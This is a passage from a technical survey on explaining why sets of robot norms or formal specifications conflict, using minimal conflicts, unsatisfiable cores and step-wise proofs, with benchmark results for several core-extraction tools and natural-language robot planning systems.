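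Properties about order and repetition were harder. In a block-stacking domain, the symbolic method solved ten tasks with one such property, two with four, and none with eight. In a shopping domain, it solved eight tasks with ten properties. Eifler and colleagues conclude that the analysis is reasonably effective for up to four or five of these properties, and sometimes more.

### Plans of bounded length

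One can also fix the length of the plan and test a set of norms with a satisfiability solver, as Raman and Kress-Gazit do. A core returned by the solver shows only that no plan of that length satisfies all the norms in it.

If the program allowed the shopping robot only two actions, norms 1 and 2 would conflict by themselves. An owner who saw this core would think that the robot can't run the errand without stealing and that the emergency money is irrelevant.

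Any witness plan that a bounded search finds is a real plan, whatever the bound. The claim that no plan satisfies every norm in the set needs a further argument, because the search could miss a plan that exceeds the bound.

A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a task with 512 possible states has a plan of at most 511 actions or no plan at all. But n true-or-false propositions allow up to 2ⁿ states, so this limit is usually far too high to be useful.

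Bongartz (2018), in *Explaining Unsolvable Planning Tasks with Unsatisfiable Cores*, uses the cores themselves to stop earlier. The program forbids plans from repeating a state, keeps the rules about actions fixed, and lets the solver drop parts of the initial state and the goal. For each length, it then looks at the minimal conflicts:

- If one contains only facts about the initial state, the agent can't act for that many steps from the start without repeating a state. No longer plan can exist either.
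- If one contains only goals, the same reasoning applies backwards from the goal.
- If every conflict mixes the two, a longer plan might work, so the program adds a step.

When a task has no plan, the states that the agent can reach don't overlap with the states from which it could reach the goal. At least one of these groups must contain at most half of all the states, and a path inside that group can't be longer than that without repeating a state. So the program needs to search only about half as far as the general limit.

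In practice the search can stop much sooner. One of Bongartz's examples is a puzzle on a three-by-three board in which each move empties one square and fills two others. The board has 512 possible positions, but the program proved the puzzle unsolvable at length five, when the moves had run out. The minimal conflicts differed at each of the four shorter lengths. Someone who saw the conflicts for only one of those lengths could easily mistake an effect of the length limit for a feature of the puzzle.

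### Facts as members of a conflict

The money conflict depends on the purse holding 10. If the program keeps that fact in the background, it returns norms 1, 2 and 3, and the owner may conclude that these norms never fit together. To avoid this, the program can put the fact on the list of things that it may remove. The minimal conflict is then:

{norm 1, norm 2, norm 3, "the purse holds 10"}

The answer is now "these rules clash because the purse holds 10" instead of just "these rules clash". The conflict between norms 4 and 5 is unchanged, so the owner can see that more money would resolve one conflict but not the other. There are now eight minimal repairs instead of six, because the owner can also add money to the purse and give up either norm 4 or norm 5.

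The program can treat other facts in the same way. If the list also includes the price of 20, the price becomes part of the money conflict, since a cheaper item would also resolve it. The amount of emergency money does not become part of the conflict, because norm 3 forbids the robot to use any of it.

Removing a fact must leave open whether it is true. In the planning language that Fouilhé and colleagues use, a state is a list of facts, and any fact not listed counts as false. Deleting "the purse holds 10" could therefore leave the robot with no money, which makes its task harder and breaks monotonicity. Bongartz avoids this problem. In one example, dropping the fact that a square is empty produces two tasks, one with the square empty and one with it filled, and the relaxed task counts as solvable if either is.

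It is better for a program to treat only the facts that someone might change as removable. If every fact were removable, the money conflict would also include the rule that a buyer needs enough money to cover the price. Even with this restriction, the owner can't work out how much to add from "the purse might hold any amount."

Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, look for the smallest changes to resources or time windows that remove a conflict. In their example, a rover has to upload data about rock samples to a satellite between times 4 and 6, but it can't upload the data for both sample 0 and sample 2. To upload both, it would need the window to open three units earlier or close one unit later. Both changes are minimal because neither includes the other.

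For the shopping robot, the smallest change is to put 20 in the purse. If the shopkeeper may also lower the price, the owner and the shopkeeper can divide the missing 10 between them in eleven ways, using whole units. Each division is minimal, so a program that offers changes to several facts at once can produce a long list for even a simple conflict.

To find these changes, Eifler and colleagues save time by reusing results from stricter versions of the task instead of analysing each version from scratch. They can do this because every plan for a strict version also works in a looser one. Their tests used up to five plan properties per task and a limit of two hours. Of 408 tasks with time windows, their program finished 205 when it started from scratch and 293 when it continued each search from where the previous one had stopped. On 160 tasks with limited resources, carrying over only the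 sets of goals already achieved worked better, raising the number finished from 61 to 81.

### A witness plan for each member

The owner can check from four short plans that every member of the money conflict is necessary:

| Member removed | Witness plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm 1 | leave | The robot comes home with nothing. |
| Norm 2 | pick up, leave | The robot steals the item. |
| Norm 3 | pick up, buy with the emergency money, leave | The robot pays but uses forbidden money. |
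| "The purse holds 10" | pick up, buy, leave | The robot keeps norms 1, 2 and 3, with 20 in the purse. |

The robot could carry out any of the first three plans today. It could have carried out the fourth if the owner had packed the purse differently.

The program lists the theft as a witness plan only to show that the conflict depends on norm 2, not to recommend it. If the owner would never consider theft, the program can move norm 2 into the background. It then reports that, given the ban on theft, the errand conflicts with the ban on emergency money while the purse holds 10. The plans an owner has to look at therefore depend on what the program treats as background.

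A witness plan also doesn't have to follow the norms outside the conflict. All four plans in the table meet the deadline, but none includes helping the customer. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface that gives users something closer to a full set of options. The user suggests some actions, and if they don't all fit into a plan, the program looks for the largest combinations that do and lets the user choose. For the robot's norms, this would mean six plans, one for each minimal repair. These plans are more useful than witness plans for deciding what to do, but the owner would have to compare them to work out which norms conflict.

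### What a conflict leaves open

A minimal conflict shows that at least one norm in the set must be violated, but choosing which one requires a ranking of the norms. Suppose one owner cares more about the errand than about the emergency money, and another cares more about the money. Their robots face the same minimal conflict, but the first owner's robot should pay and the second owner's should come home with nothing.

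*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) argues that a planner should return a plan for every achievable combination of soft goals to which no other soft goal can be added, because it doesn't know which combination the user would prefer. The user can then choose a plan, or supply a ranking so that the planner can choose. In a user study, Fouilhé and colleagues kept planning separate from the user's preferences by hiding the value of each goal from the planner.

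Breaking as few norms as possible requires no ranking, which may make it seem fairer, but it means counting a theft and a late departure equally. The owner would also still have to choose among all six minimal repairs, since each gives up two norms.

Resolving one conflict can also reveal a larger one. Suppose the owner sees that norms 4 and 5 conflict and extends the deadline by one action, the smallest change that resolves the conflict. The robot can now help the customer and leave on the fourth action. But if it also has to bring the item, it needs five actions even if it steals, so norms 1, 4 and 5 form a new minimal conflict. If the owner extends the deadline to five actions, norms 1, 2, 4 and 5 conflict, because paying takes one more action. The robot can satisfy all four norms only with a deadline of six actions, and it then has to pay with the emergency money.

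No plan could satisfy these larger sets even at the start, but they weren't minimal because they contained norms 4 and 5, which already conflicted with each other. So resolving one conflict may take a much smaller change than letting the robot comply with all the relevant norms. An owner who wants to know what full compliance would take has to ask about all those norms at once.

### Encodings and flat lists

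A minimal conflict also depends on how the problem is encoded. Beynier, Mailly and colleagues, in *Explaining the Lack of Locally Envy-Free Allocations*, study a fairness problem in which each person in a social network must receive exactly one item and nobody may prefer a neighbour's item to their own. When no such allocation exists, a program can find minimal conflicts among the clauses that encode the problem. Beynier and colleagues argue that these conflicts are only a starting point for an explanation, because they depend heavily on the encoding, they are flat lists that don't show the reasoning, and there are usually many of them.

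Suppose eight people all like the same item least, and each of them has a neighbour. Whoever gets that item will envy a neighbour, so none of them can have it, but somebody must. This explanation needs nine clauses, one for each person and one requiring that somebody gets the item. The basic encoding lacks the last clause because it follows from the requirements that everyone gets an item and no two people share one. Without it, the program can return a minimal conflict of 212 clauses, which together show that eight people can't each have a different one of the remaining seven items.

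To fix this, they add such redundant clauses to the encoding. The clauses don't change which allocations are possible, but they allow shorter conflicts. In experiments with three to eight people, adding them made the smallest conflicts shorter on average.

This works because nobody wants to repeal the rule that an item must go to someone. It is riskier with norms. Norm 3 and the contents of the purse together imply that the robot may spend at most 10. If a program added this limit to the list as a separate norm, removing norm 3 would no longer resolve the money conflict, and the owner would get a longer repair than necessary. Derived statements can help explain a conflict, but the program has to record their sources and withdraw the statements when those sources are removed.

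The encoding also affects the size of a conflict. If the owner had written norms 1 and 2 as one rule, "bring the item home without stealing it", the money conflict would contain two norms instead of three. The clash would be the same, but the owner could no longer see that allowing theft would resolve it.

### Explaining a conflict step by step

To address the problem of flat lists, Beynier and colleagues turn each clause into an implication and link the implications in a graph. Their program starts with something that must be true, such as "person 2 must get an item", and considers each possibility in turn. It follows the implications until each case ends in a contradiction, and prints a sentence for each step.

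For the robot, the same procedure would give something like this:

1. Suppose the robot keeps norms 1, 2 and 3.
2. By norm 1, it is outside with the item at some point.
3. By norm 2, it has bought the item by then, which costs 20.
4. By norm 3, the money came from the purse.
5. The purse holds only 10, which is a contradiction.

The list {1, 2, 3, "the purse holds 10"} contains the same premises, but a reader has to work out the rest.

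A printed proof can also be very long. The number of cases depends on which minimal conflict the program explains. For the eight people, the conflict with nine clauses has eight cases, one for each person who might get the unpopular item. The conflict with 212 clauses has 8⁸ cases, or nearly 17 million.

Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, let the reader choose how much detail to see. They explain the solution of a puzzle as a series of steps, each of which uses a few known facts and constraints to derive something new. If a step is still too hard, the program offers a nested explanation, which assumes that the step's conclusion is false and derives a contradiction using only the constraints from that step. Each step in the nested explanation must be easier than the original one, according to a cost function.

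An owner might first read that norm 3 prevents the robot from buying the item because the purse holds only 10. Only an owner who finds this unclear needs to see the nested explanation, which can start by supposing that the robot does buy the item. The robot would then have to pay 20, but the purse covers only 10, so the rest would have to come from the emergency money, and norm 3 forbids using it.

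Each of these steps relies on its own minimal conflict, because a conclusion follows from premises exactly when the premises conflict with the conclusion's negation. Step-by-step explanation therefore still needs the methods for finding minimal conflicts, but applies them to smaller questions.

For planning tasks, a program can also identify the point that no attempt can get past. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) suggests relaxing the constraints from a user's question until a plan exists, then identifying which milestone those constraints block. For the robot, the milestone is buying the item. This explanation is shorter than a proof, but the owner has to trust that the robot can't get past that point.

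### Choosing which conflict to show

The robot has two minimal conflicts, but larger tasks can have far more than anyone would read, so a program has to select which to show. One of Fouilhé and colleagues' tasks, planning a family's afternoon, had 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

Choosing the conflict with the fewest members is simple, but it would always present norms 4 and 5 to the shopping robot's owner, even if the owner had asked about the item. It also favors rules that happen to combine several requirements. Beynier and colleagues also found that many conflicts tied for the smallest number of clauses, and that choosing those that involved the fewest people reduced the number of ties most clearly.

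A program can instead choose conflicts that are easy for the listener to understand. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) does this for puzzles by weighting each constraint by its difficulty and looking for the explanation with the lowest total weight. An owner who checks the purse every morning might find the money conflict easier to understand than the deadline conflict, although it has more members. But somebody has to set the weights, which differ between people. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes each explanation by features such as the facts and constraints it uses, so that a program can learn people's preferences.

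The third option is to choose which conflicts to show based on the question. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) does this for users who revise their goals in rounds. If a new set of goals is unsolvable, the program shows only the conflicts that include a goal added since the last round, so the user can see the effect of the latest change.

Fouilhé and colleagues give a rule for questions about an existing plan. Let A be the norms that the user asks about and T the norms that the plan keeps. The program takes every minimal conflict that lies entirely within A and T, removes the members of A, and keeps the smallest sets that remain:

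min { C ∖ A : C is a minimal conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ A }

Here "min" discards any set that contains another one. Suppose the robot walks straight out of the shop, so it keeps norms 2, 3 and 4. If the owner asks why it didn't bring the item, the answer is norms 2 and 3, because the only conflict within norms 1 to 4 is the one over money. If the owner asks why it didn't help the customer, the answer is norm 4.

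Relevance seems the best criterion to apply first, because it needs no weights and doesn't reward combined rules. It also often shortens the list. When Eifler and colleagues asked their program random questions about five goals at a time, the average answer had fewer than seven minimal conflicts in 34 of 37 task families. One can then choose among the remaining conflicts by size or familiarity.

Sometimes no single conflict explains the problem well, as with the robot that had time for only nine of its 20 tasks. In a card game that Eifler and colleagues analysed, the player could finish any two of the four suits but not three. A user who asks why the plan doesn't finish clubs might hear that doing so would rule out finishing both hearts and spades, and wrongly conclude that those two suits are special. Eifler and colleagues suggest saying instead that the player can finish only two suits.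 They leave finding such summaries automatically to future work.

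## Experiments on the speed and size of computed conflicts

A shop owner who asks why the robot couldn't comply might wait a few seconds for an answer, or a few minutes if it matters, but probably wouldn't read a list of a hundred rules. So a program has to find short conflicts quickly. Researchers test both speed and size by running programs on a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems, and recording how many problems each program solves within a time limit and how many rules are in each conflict it finds.

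### Robot specifications written by students

Third-year computer science students in a university course wrote 227 specifications for Lego robots. In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021), Maoz and Shalom used the 40 unrealizable GR(1) specifications among them as one benchmark to test two algorithms, QuickCore and Punch.

QuickCore finds one minimal unrealizable core. Each realizability check means solving a game, which usually takes longer when the agent has more recurring goals, so QuickCore deals with the goals first:

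1. It checks whether the specification is still unrealizable without any goals. If so, it discards them all, along with the assumptions about what the environment does again and again, which no longer make a difference. If not, it looks for a minimal set of goals that keeps the specification unrealizable.
2. It shrinks the set of safety rules in the same way.
3. It tries removing the initial conditions one at a time. The agent's winning positions don't depend on where the game starts, so the program computes them once and then only checks whether the agent can start in one.

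The first two steps use delta debugging, a software-testing method that removes blocks of rules and switches to smaller blocks when that stops working.

Maoz and Shalom's example is a lift with three floors and nine rules. QuickCore returns three of the rules: the lift must start on the first floor, it must never move up unless somebody has pressed a button, and it must keep visiting the second floor. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't leave the first floor, so it never reaches the second.

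QuickCore helped most on the hardest problems. On the newer student specifications that took delta debugging alone between 10 and 100 seconds, QuickCore needed about 6 per cent of that time, and on those that took longer, it needed under 2 per cent. Delta debugging was faster than QuickXplain here, although QuickXplain has the better worst-case bound on the number of tests. A method with a better bound can still be slower, because some tests take much longer than others.

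The cores had about five rules on average, out of roughly 25 in a specification. QuickCore's cores were on average less than one rule larger than the smallest that Maoz and Shalom found, even though QuickCore doesn't look for the smallest core.

A core can also leave out a rule that contributes to the conflict. The specification language has shortcuts that a program translates into basic rules. Suppose an engineer defines a flag that starts off, then writes that a light is on at the start and always matches the flag. A program that searches only the two rules about the light will report them as the core, although the robot could follow both if the flag started on. Maoz and Shalom therefore include the rules translated from shortcuts, such as the flag's starting value, in the search.

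Punch looks for every core. After finding one, it removes each of that core's rules in turn from the full specification. If the remaining rules are realizable, the removed rule belongs to every core. Otherwise, there is another core without that rule, and Punch searches the remaining rules in the same way. The lift has six cores, all of which contain the ban on moving up without a request. An engineer who wants to change only one rule therefore has to change this ban. Punch can report this after finding the first core and running three more checks.

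Of the 40 student specifications, 28 had more than one core and four had at least a hundred. With a limit of ten minutes, Punch found all the cores of 36. On 30 hardware specifications that researchers had artificially enlarged, it found all the cores of only six at best.

### Extractors for finite traces

Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Unsatisfiable Cores for LTLf Specifications*, adapted four existing solvers to extract cores from rules in LTLf. They ran them on 1,377 unsatisfiable problems with a limit of one hour each:

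| Program | Method | Cores returned | Shortest core, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaltaf | search designed for finite traces | 1,293 | 681 |
| trp++ | temporal resolution | 789 | 680 |
| NuSMV-B | compressed descriptions of sets of states | 248 | 213 |
| NuSMV-S | satisfiability solver, up to 50 steps | 44 | 39 |

Together, the programs found a core for all but 23 problems, and half of the cores took less than a tenth of a second each. The problems contained 98 formulas on average. The shortest cores found for each problem had a median of four members, and the longest of these had 74.

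Aaltaf, the fastest program, was quickest on 1,261 problems, but only 53 per cent of its cores were the shortest found, compared with 86 per cent for trp++ and NuSMV-B. None of the four programs guaranteed a minimal core in these tests, because Roveri and colleagues took the first core that each produced. They point out that a program could immediately return the whole specification, which would be correct but almost useless.

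*Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Core for LTL over Finite Traces* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents extractors that guarantee minimality. The best general method tries to discard half of the rules at a time. As a shortcut, it also strips the timing from the rules, uses an ordinary satisfiability solver to find a core of the timeless versions, and checks whether the corresponding original rules still conflict. If they do, it can ignore the rest.

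With a limit of five minutes, the program for computing minimal conflicts failed on about 80 of 1,292 test formulas, roughly as many as aaltaf. The two programs took nearly the same total time, so guaranteeing minimality added little time on this benchmark. In nearly 98 per cent of the cases the programs solved, the minimal conflicts had fewer than ten members.

Conflicts are even easier to find when every rule begins with "always". If a finite trace satisfies all the rules, its last state alone does too, so a program only has to look for a conflict within one state. A method based on this was more than 300 times as fast as the general one. It would work for a list containing only prohibitions, but not for one that also includes an errand or a fact about the initial state.

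Niu and colleagues also measured how often different methods return the same conflict. Deletion and halving, both with the shortcut, returned the same conflict for 589 of 1,291 formulas, and conflicts with no members in common for 642, about half. The shop owner's case, in which the answer depended on the order of the tests, is therefore not unusual.

### One conflict or all of them

In *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulae*, Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) compute all minimal conflicts with answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for it.

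The program mus2muc starts with a low limit on trace length and lists the minimal sets of rules that no trace within this limit satisfies. A second solver, which has no limit, then checks each set. If it finds a longer trace that satisfies the set, the program raises the limit to that length and searches again. This removes false conflicts, such as the one that appears among the shopping robot's norms 1, 2 and 5 when traces have at most six states.

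With a limit of five minutes per problem, mus2muc listed every minimal conflict for 1,273 of 2,079 problems, or 61 per cent. The length of the list depended heavily on the kind of problem. The 129 problems in one family of lift specifications averaged 64 minimal conflicts each. Among 935 randomly generated problems, the program completed the list for only 286. For the other 649, it had found 2.9 million minimal conflicts when time ran out, about 4,500 per problem. Ielo and colleagues say that nobody could realistically inspect so many.

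When finding only one conflict, mus2muc was faster overall than Niu and colleagues' extractors and aaltaf. It also reports conflicts as it finds them, the first ones usually within seconds, so a user who wants only a few can stop it early.

Finding a single syntax-tree core, which picks out parts of rules, is also quick. Fionda and colleagues tested their program on 2,150 formulas with a limit of two minutes. With traces of up to 64 states allowed, it found a core for 2,123 formulas, while an existing solver called BLACK found one for only 502. The average time per core ranged from under a second to 48 seconds across families of formulas.

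Splitting rules into parts can also make the list of minimal conflicts longer. In a family of 38 formulas called forobots, Ielo and colleagues found one minimal conflict per formula among whole rules, while Fionda and colleagues found three per formula among parts of rules. For the random formulas, the program by Fionda and colleagues found a median of 3,922 syntax-tree cores in two minutes with traces of up to eight states. A more precise conflict is easier to act on, but a program that returns only one will leave out more alternatives.

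Neither team reports how many members the conflicts had. Their results show that programs can produce conflicts quickly, but not that the conflicts are short enough to read.

### Explaining failed schedules

In industrial planning, a single rule can turn into more than 100,000 clauses, and proving that no plan exists may already take the solver a long time. Deletion would repeat much of that work for every rule. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell (2026), in *WhyUnsat*, start from the proof that the solver has already produced:

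1. The program extracts the clauses that the proof uses. It solves this smaller problem again, which usually gives a proof with even fewer clauses, and repeats this until the reductions become small.
2. It looks for a small set of the user's constraints that covers all the remaining clauses, and shows this set to the user immediately.
3. It runs deletion on the set, testing several constraints at once on different processors, until the conflict is minimal.

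The set shown in step 2 is always a core but may contain unnecessary constraints. A user who can already see the problem can stop there.

One of their examples has 200 tasks, six machines and about 1.5 million clauses. The solver took about six seconds to prove that no schedule exists. WhyUnsat took 6.2 seconds to produce a core with eight members and another 2.3 seconds to prove it minimal. One member is a general description of the scheduling problem. The others are:

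- Task 112 must run between hours 20 and 50, and takes 10 hours on machine 3 or 12 on machine 6.
- Task 137 must run between hours 20 and 50, and takes 11 hours on machine 3 or 12 on machine 6.
- Tasks 191 and 199 must each run between hours 30 and 50, and take as long as task 137 (two members).
- Machines 3 and 6 can each run only one task at a time (two members).
- Task 112 must end before task 137 starts.

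The listed constraints conflict because two machines can't fit tasks 137, 191 and 199 in the time available. Task 112 can't end before hour 30, so the three tasks all have to run between hours 30 and 50. Each takes at least 11 hours, so each machine has time for only one of them. The program reduces the whole problem to eight constraints in a few seconds, but the user still has to work out this argument.

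Nieuwenhuis and colleagues used 20 problems of each of three kinds, with a limit of ten minutes. They compared WhyUnsat with older programs, including one called MUSer2. The table gives average times in seconds, with unfinished runs counted as 600:

| Problems | Members of WhyUnsat's minimal conflicts | WhyUnsat: first core | WhyUnsat: minimal | MUSer2: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 to 36 | 22.6 | 40.4 | 187.3 |
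| Timetabling | 15 to 59 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 307 |
| Event planning | 3 to 7 | 3.5 | 46.7 | 14.1 |

WhyUnsat finished all 60 problems and MUSer2 finished 51. WhyUnsat ran on 16 processor cores, which may account for part of its lead. On 21 of the 40 scheduling and timetabling problems, the first conflict it showed was already minimal, and on the rest the first conflict had at most ten unnecessary members. A minimal conflict with 59 members is still a lot to read.

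Each event-planning problem had at least two separate conflicts, one small and one large. WhyUnsat's minimal conflicts had three members in 18 of the 20 problems, while MUSer2's had between 11 and 24. Both programs gave correct, minimal answers, but MUSer2 was about three times as fast, so a comparison of speed alone would favour the program with the worse explanations. The small conflicts took longer to find because the solver's tests became harder as the set shrank. WhyUnsat's first cores on these problems had 15 to 26 members, so a user who stopped there would also have missed the short explanation.

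### What the problems represent

Few of these problems are about norms. Of Roveri and colleagues' 1,377 problems, 925 are random combinations of standard patterns of a kind companies use to describe business processes. Many of the others describe hardware, counters or lifts, or are formulas that researchers designed to get harder as they grow. A random combination of patterns can have thousands of conflicts because nobody tried to make its rules fit together, so its conflict count is weak evidence of how many conflicts to expect in a carefully written rulebook.

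Combining several rules into one makes cores look shorter in benchmarks too. In Roveri and colleagues' collection, 20 problems about a hardware buffer each consist of one long formula. A program that works on whole formulas can only return that formula, so its core gets the best possible score, one member, without explaining the conflict. In the WhyUnsat example, the general description of the scheduling problem counts as one of the core's eight members, although it accounts for 295,414 clauses.

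The student specifications are better evidence because people wrote them for robots and made real mistakes. But the students had no previous experience with temporal logic. Maoz and Shalom say they don't know whether engineers would write similar specifications, and they didn't test whether a core of five rules helps an engineer understand what went wrong.

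## Robots and planning systems that explain impossible tasks

Even a short core of five formulas doesn't help a shop owner who can't read temporal logic. Several working systems accept a task in English and, when the task is impossible, explain why in English. They translate the user's words into formulas and the conflicting formulas back into words, and either translation can go wrong.

### Diagnosing a game of hide-and-seek

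LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning) is an open-source toolkit for programming robots in structured English, a small set of sentence patterns that translate directly into LTL. The user describes the task, states assumptions about the environment and supplies a map. The toolkit then tries to build a controller that performs the task in every environment the assumptions allow.

In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit use it to program a robot to play hide-and-seek. The robot starts on the porch of a house, counting while the other player hides. When it hears a whistle, it should stop counting and start seeking. It should hide after it finds the other player, and count again after the other player finds it. It may never have two of these roles at once. No controller can meet all these requirements, but it is hard to see why from the sentences.

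The toolkit narrows down the failure with a series of tests:

1. It checks whether a controller exists. If one does but never changes state, the toolkit warns the user that the solution is trivial.
2. If there is no controller, it checks whether the robot's starting conditions contradict each other or the safety rules.
3. It checks for deadlock, where the robot has no permitted move. If every behaviour of the environment leads there, the safety rules are unsatisfiable. If only some do, they are unrealizable.
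4. If there is no deadlock, it adds the goals one at a time until no controller exists, and reports the last goal added as the one the robot can't reach.

The result of Test 4 depends on the order of the goals. For the robot that can visit the east room or the west room but not both, the test identifies whichever goal the user wrote second as the cause of the failure.

In hide-and-seek, the toolkit finds that the environment can force the robot to break a safety rule, and it highlights the relevant sentences. The user can then play a game as the robot against the environment. On the first turn, the robot's sensor reports that the other player has been found, although the robot is still counting. One rule now requires the robot to hide, another requires it to keep counting until the whistle, and a third forbids doing both, so the screen displays "Checkmate: no possible system moves".

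Those three rules form a minimal unrealizable core, but this version of the toolkit can't separate them from the robot's other safety rules. There are two similar cores, because the robot can also hear the whistle while it is hiding, or the other player can find the robot while it is seeking. Either event gives the robot two roles. A user who repairs only the conflict from the first turn will lose the next game too. Raman and Kress-Gazit's repair adds assumptions for all three roles, so that each signal comes only when the robot is ready for it.

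The printed example also contains a small mistranslation. One sentence forbids the robot from seeking when the other player has found it, but the formula beside it forbids seeking while counting. A user who saw only the highlighted sentence would look for the conflict in the wrong place.

A controller can also exist only because the user's assumptions contradict each other. Suppose the user mistakenly assumes that the robot always both hears and doesn't hear the whistle. No environment fits this assumption, so every controller counts as correct. The toolkit returns one with a single state, in which the robot stays on the porch and counts forever. Test 1 detects this mistake.

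In *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit start with a working task for the robot that takes hazardous items to the porch, then delete the assumption that it never meets anyone there. This makes the task unrealizable, because the robot has to stay with a person it meets but may not stay on the porch empty-handed. The toolkit finds a conflict among the robot's rules, even though none of them has changed. The game is more helpful here, because the user sees a person appear on the porch and can decide whether that could really happen.

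### Answering in the user's own words

The system in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) lets users give instructions in ordinary English. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version.

Suppose a user tells the robot not to go to the kitchen, to go to the kitchen, and to keep its camera on. The system handles this as follows:

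1. A parser finds the verb in each sentence and the words that belong to it, with the help of VerbNet, a database of English verbs.
2. The system turns each instruction into formulas. "Go to the kitchen" becomes three. "Visited" is false at the start, it becomes true when the robot is in the kitchen and stays true from then on, and it must be true again and again. The detour is necessary because GR(1) allows only recurring goals.
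3. The system finds that no controller exists and extracts a core, which contains the ban on the kitchen, the rule that defines "visited", and the goal.
4. It looks up each of these formulas in a generation tree, a record of which sentence each formula came from and by what steps.

The reply identifies going to the kitchen as the goal the robot can't achieve. It quotes the two conflicting sentences and gives the system's reading of each, "Do not go to 'kitchen'" and "Visit 'kitchen'". It doesn't mention the camera. The user never wrote a rule defining "visited", but the system can use the tree to trace that rule back to a sentence the user did write. Printing the system's reading next to the user's sentence can also help the user notice a mistranslation.

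The main example is a robot assistant in a small hospital. It has four instructions:

- Keep the camera off in restricted areas, meaning everywhere but the lounge, the closet and the kitchen.
- Stay out of the lounge.
- Start in hall C.
- Keep the camera on at all times.

All four belong to the conflict. The instruction about restricted areas expands into a separate rule for each of nine areas, but the reply lists only halls C, N and W. The robot must have its camera on as soon as it starts. The lounge is the only place within one step where the camera is allowed, and another instruction rules it out.

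The reply leaves out the map because the system treats the building's layout as background. A user who doesn't know that the lounge is next to hall C will have trouble seeing why the ban on the lounge matters. Leaving the contents of the purse out of the money conflict is the same kind of omission.

In another example, the robot starts in the closet and has to carry meals from the kitchen to six patient rooms without entering any public room. Hall C is public, so the robot can't make all the deliveries. The system analyses one goal at a time, and here it explains only why the robot can't deliver to room 1. The user has to find out separately whether the robot can deliver to the other five rooms.

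If the user says "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the robot can obey both as long as the user stays out of the kitchen. Because the instructions are satisfiable but unrealizable, the system offers a game instead of a written reply. In the game, the environment moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to make the robot follow, the system blocks the move and shows the instruction that forbids it. The user can then drop that instruction or add an assumption that the person never enters the kitchen, but the system doesn't suggest either repair.

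Lignos and colleagues tested how well the system understands commands. Fourteen people directed a simulated robot through a building to find and defuse bombs, without knowing which words the system could handle. It understood 526 of the 559 commands in the analysis, or 94 per cent, and everyone completed the task. When it failed, it usually gave a usable reason. For instance, one user was told that the system could not resolve the word "it" in a command to defuse a bomb.

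The 94 per cent could include some mistranslations. Lignos and colleagues classified the commands automatically from the system's responses, so a command the system accepted but misread would count as understood. The experiment also tested only the first of the two translations, because no participant had to make sense of an explanation for an impossible task.

*Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) treats failure to build a controller as a sign that the instructions or assumptions are inconsistent, and proposes resolving ambiguities through dialogue before the mission begins.

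### Asking why the robot did something else

The hospital robot explains why it can't start a task, while Kasenberg and colleagues' program answers questions about what a robot has already done. The robot's norms have priorities and weights. It will break any number of low-priority norms to keep one with a higher priority. Among norms of equal priority, it adds up the weights, so it breaks two norms to keep a third only if the third weighs more than the other two combined.

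In their main example, the shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot has enough money for either but not for both. It should bring home as many items as possible, but the ban on shoplifting has a higher priority. The robot buys the glasses and leaves. Its owner asks why it didn't leave with everything, and the program works out an answer in four steps:

1. It checks that the question is based on something true. If the owner had asked why the robot bought nothing, the program would just reply that it bought the glasses.
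2. It looks for any plan that does what the owner asked about, ignoring the robot's norms. If there is none, it reports that the alternative was impossible.
3. If there is one, it gives the alternative a higher priority than every norm and plans again. This produces the least bad way of doing what the owner asked about.
4. It compares the norms that this plan breaks with those that the robot actually broke.

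Here the least bad alternative is to pick up both items, pay for the watch and walk out. The program replies that the robot could have left with everything, "but that would have violated more important rules". If the owner asks which rules, it answers that the robot would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. If the owner asks why that would be worse, it answers that stealing the glasses is worse than coming home without the watch.

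This explains the robot's choice well, but not why it had to choose. The owner hears about the ban on theft but not about money, although the robot could have bought both items if it had carried more. A minimal conflict that includes facts would consist of the errand, the ban on theft, the two prices and the amount in the purse.

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the owner can change the robot's norms during the conversation. "You must not leave the store" adds a norm, and "You may leave the store" removes it. The owner can also ask the robot to suppose that a norm didn't apply. In one dialogue, the owner asks it to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything home. The robot replies that it would have left the store without breaking any rules, and the owner makes the change permanent by saying "Make it so".

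An owner can use this feature to carry out the deletion method by hand, imagining one norm removed at a time and asking which others the robot would still break. This works in the shop example with the glasses and the watch. For the robot with five norms and two separate conflicts, the owner would have to try removing pairs of norms.

The system has other limits. The owner must state exactly which norm to remove, and a new norm automatically outranks all the earlier ones. The owner can pose hypothetical changes only to norms, and so cannot ask what the robot would have done with more money.

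### When the alternative is impossible

The owner can also ask why the robot didn't buy everything. Both items together cost more money than the robot has, so step 2 finds no plan, and the program replies, "It was impossible for me to buy everything." The program doesn't look for the cause and stores no further information, so the owner wouldn't learn more by asking a follow-up question.

The explanation here has to come from the facts. Step 2 leaves out the robot's norms, so a minimal conflict made up only of norms would contain just the owner's request, which wouldn't help.

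Suppose the glasses and the watch cost 20 each and the robot has 20. When step 2 fails, the program could keep the request fixed and run deletion on the facts that somebody might be able to change:

| Fact left open | Is there a plan that buys both? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shop closes at six. | No | irrelevant |
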